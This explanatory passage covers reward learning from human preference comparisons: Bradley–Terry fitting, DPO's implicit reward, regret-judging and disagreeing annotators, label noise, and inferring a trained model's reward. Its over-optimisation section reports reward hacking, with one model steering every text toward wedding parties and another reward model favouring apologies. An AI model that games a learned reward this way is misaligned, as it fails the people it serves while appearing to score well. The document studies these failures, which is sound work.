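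The temperature is still unknown. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling it has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so either change would make annotators who picked the better response 90% of the time pick it only 75% of the time. Not knowing the temperature was fairly harmless in a sequential problem with one agent, but it matters more for language models, because developers normally weigh the reward against a penalty for changing the model too much, and the reward's scale affects that balance.

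Comparisons can also be used to test the behavioural model. The log policy is a reward that always fits a single agent's policy perfectly, but the Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit a set of comparisons. Ten responses, for example, form 45 pairs, but their rewards have only nine independent differences. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time for the model to fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states the general condition that a reward fits exactly only if the log odds around every cycle of comparisons add up to zero.

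*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no reward fits people's real choice probabilities, training with enough data finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to them. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, weighted by how often annotators compared each pair. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was right and 6.6 when it was wrong. The inferred reward converged on the same target in both cases, so convergence is not evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is right.

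Coverage still matters. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data alone can't show whether A is better than C.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores but penalises departures from a reference policy π_ref, normally the same language model before this stage of training. For each prompt, the objective is to maximise

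Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summing over responses y.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every response. If we call that value c(x), then

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x).

Computing c(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. The log odds that someone prefers A to B are therefore

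β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)).

DPO adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under this formula. After training, β log(π/π_ref) is an implicit reward.

The identity closely resembles the earlier formula for recovering a reward from a log policy, which is r = τ log π + V when there is no next state. Here c(x) takes the place of V. One difference is that the identity uses the log-ratio of the policy to a reference policy. Suppose the reference model gives a careful answer to some question once in 1,000 times and a glib one otherwise, people prefer the careful answer 95% of the time, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives the careful answer 27% of the time. β times the log-ratio gives the correct reward gap of 2.94, but β log π alone would suggest that the glib answer is better by 0.51. Errors in the preference rate can also matter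 a lot. If the developer had estimated 99% instead of 95%, the trained model would give the careful answer 91% of the time.

The two formulas also use different policies. The log-policy reward is calculated from the behaviour of the person whose preferences we want to know, and it assumes that this person makes softmax choices. In DPO, the policy is the language model's, and its form follows from the training objective. DPO still assumes that people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model.

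Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward has an equivalent version of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided that the policy π is unrestricted. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) considers networks that can represent only some policies. For these networks, DPO finds the best fit among the rewards that those policies imply, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often.

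Implicit rewards also seem to generalise less well than separate reward models. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested them on five kinds of unfamiliar data in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, and found that accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 55% of pairs, barely better than guessing. A separate reward model of the same size scored 70%. The two models came from different developers, so the gap may not be due to DPO.

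### Annotators who look ahead

In robotics and games, annotators usually compare short clips of behaviour. The standard assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a car. In one, the car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

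Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best ones. Regret is the sum over steps of V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where V* and Q* are the state and action values under the best policy. When each action has only one possible outcome, regret equals the value of the starting state minus the sum of the clip's rewards and the value of its final state.

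To test this, they taught 50 people what each event in a delivery van's trip across a grid was worth in dollars, then showed them clips of the van and collected 1,812 preferences. The regret model gave people's answers a geometric mean probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. The regret model also learned good rewards from fewer preferences, but with enough data both models led to near-optimal driving.

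In the shopper example, someone who uses regret to compare an evening of shopping with an evening of toast, both starting from an empty fridge, will prefer shopping 60% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes that the person compares summed reward will infer that shopping itself is worth 0.42 more than toast, when it is worth 1 less.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues prove that mistaking the optimal advantage, Q* − V*, for the reward does not change which policies are optimal, provided the observer learns the advantage exactly. The advantage is the true reward with potential shaping, so it can still fail in a new environment, as it would if the fridge broke.

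Comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step, which matters in tasks that can end. A robot that loses 1 point per step will hurry to its goal and one that gains 1 point per step will avoid it, but both rewards give the same preferences between clips. If the learned function gives some loop of actions a positive total, planning will favour repeating that loop forever. Knox and colleagues compared planning with the learned function as a reward against picking the action with the highest score. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better in 73 of them. Including clips in which the task has already ended, with zero reward, reduced the problem.

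Language-model developers usually treat each reply as a separate task, even though the conversation continues. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but makes sense if annotators judge by regret, because the best reply is then always the one with the highest score. For example, annotators might prefer a clarifying question to a guess because it leads to a better answer later. The score for the question would include the value of that later answer, so the reward model might still score the question higher when the user has no chance to reply.

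The regret model assumes that annotators know roughly what the best action would be. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this assumption can fail in complicated environments, and proposes a model between regret and summed reward. Annotators can also be trained to follow one of these two rules. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that this made their choices fit the rule they were taught better, but the rewards learned from people taught to add up rewards were still comparatively poor.

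### Annotators who disagree

Developers normally pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single reward model to them. Suppose nine in ten annotators prefer a joking reply to a plain one by 0.5 units of reward, and the tenth finds the joke offensive and prefers the plain reply by 10. The joking reply wins 56% of comparisons, so the reward model rates it 0.24 higher, although its average reward across annotators is 0.55 lower. Someone who dislikes the joke by 5 already rejects it 99% of the time, so their choices would hardly change if they disliked it twice as much.

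Annotators often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites agreement rates of 76% among annotators whom OpenAI selected for consistency and 63% among Anthropic's. The pooled choices would look the same, with an agreement rate of about 63%, whether everyone had the same preferences and picked the better response three times in four, or three quarters of people always preferred one response and the rest always preferred the other.

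*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooling annotators' comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. This rule gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three groups of people, of equal size, who want summaries of different lengths.

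| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for people who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for people who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for people who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Medium-length summaries win narrowly, even though they have the lowest average reward. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. In another example, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. The option with the highest Borda count was not the one with the highest estimated average reward, and a moderate shift in the mix of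 alternatives changed which option came first.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average reward this can lose. It assumes that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. If each person makes one comparison and the temperature is 0.2, every method has a worst case in which it achieves no more than about 39% of the best possible average. This limit falls as the temperature drops and people's choices become less noisy, because the choices then reveal less about how strongly people feel. RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees than Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. When a penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference policy, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to RLHF's can grow exponentially as the temperature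 falls.

More comparisons of the same kind can't solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another from the same annotator is enough to improve on DPO, but not to recover the average reward exactly.

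### When a comparison is hard

Annotators also find some comparisons harder than others. Xing distinguishes two reasons for a nearly even split. The responses may be almost equally good, or one may be much better in a way that annotators rarely notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Xing writes the log odds for each comparison as

b + w × (true reward gap),

where w measures how much attention the annotator pays to the relevant difference and b is a default tendency, such as a preference for the longer response. A gap of 0.2 with w = 1 and a gap of 4 with w = 0.05 both produce a 55% preference. The Bradley–Terry model treats them both as small gaps.

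If w varies between pairs, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks above A because people prefer B to C much more often than they prefer A to C.

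Low attention also makes labels less informative. If a developer knows that two responses differ by 1 but not which is better, identifying the better one with a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when w is 1 and at least 324 when w is 0.1. If b is unknown, no number of labels is enough. Xing proves that any reward fits any set of choice probabilities with suitable defaults, much as any reward fits a person's behaviour with a suitable planner. The cycle condition doesn't always help. If everyone favours confident-sounding responses to the same degree, the log odds still add up to zero, and the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

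Xing looked for violations of the condition in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% when Xing simulated votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The excess is small, though one that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It doesn't show that inattention is the cause, since pooling different people and prompts can also create cycles.

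Noise that affects every comparison equally is less harmful. If a tenth of labels are flipped at random, an option preferred 95% of the time appears to be preferred 86% of the time, so the preference looks weaker but doesn't reverse. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy was 84.3% without added noise and between 80.8% and 84.6% when the labels were shifted systematically. Random labels reduced accuracy more, but the decline was gradual.

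This may explain why estimated label noise is a poor guide to a dataset's quality. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 48% of the labels are wrong in SHP, a large preference dataset, but only 1.4% in another, PKU-SafeRLHF. Yet Pukdee and colleagues got slightly better results from SHP when they trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each dataset and tested them on general instructions. The model trained on SHP agreed with the test labels 78% of the time, and the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF agreed 75% of the time. SHP's comparisons covered the test questions much better. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model and not with people.

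Developers can also drop the assumption that choice probabilities follow the logistic curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, trains a policy without specifying the curve that links reward gaps to choices. The method still assumes that each choice depends on a single reward gap, so it doesn't solve the problems caused by pooling annotators or by varying attention.

### Over-optimisation

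Training a language model to maximise a learned reward favours the responses that the reward model scores too highly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early case at OpenAI, where a team accidentally trained a model too hard to maximise a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored very highly, so the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

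A simple calculation shows why the true reward can rise before it falls. Suppose a reward model scores ordinary responses correctly, and their rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One response in 1,000 is a grovelling apology with a true reward of −5, but the model scores it 10. The developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

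| Responses sampled | Chance of an apology | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −1.97 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern by using a large reward model in place of human judges, which let them calculate the "true" reward of any response. When they kept the best of several samples, the true reward was approximately d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The true reward therefore peaks at d = a/(2b), while the learned reward keeps rising.

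*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later work, reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way as the trained model moves further from the reference, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the one before. A model that reasons better when judging responses is not necessarily harder to exploit.

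### Inferring a language model's reward from its outputs

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies inverse reinforcement learning to the trained language model itself. It treats the outputs of an RLHF-trained model as expert demonstrations and uses a maximum-margin method to search for a reward that separates those outputs from alternatives as widely as possible. The aim is to help auditors find out what a model's training rewarded.

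An auditor with full access to the model can calculate the policy from the probabilities the model assigns to responses, whereas someone observing a person has to estimate it. The training objective also supplies the behavioural model. If training reached the optimum, and the auditor has the reference model and knows β, then β log(π/π_ref) equals the training reward up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, so this quantity may differ from the reward. An auditor who sees only outputs has to estimate the probabilities, and those of rare responses are again the hardest to estimate.

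Even if the method worked perfectly, it would recover the reward used in training, mistakes included. For OpenAI's wedding-party model, it would show that training rewarded weddings, but it wouldn't show that anyone wanted them.
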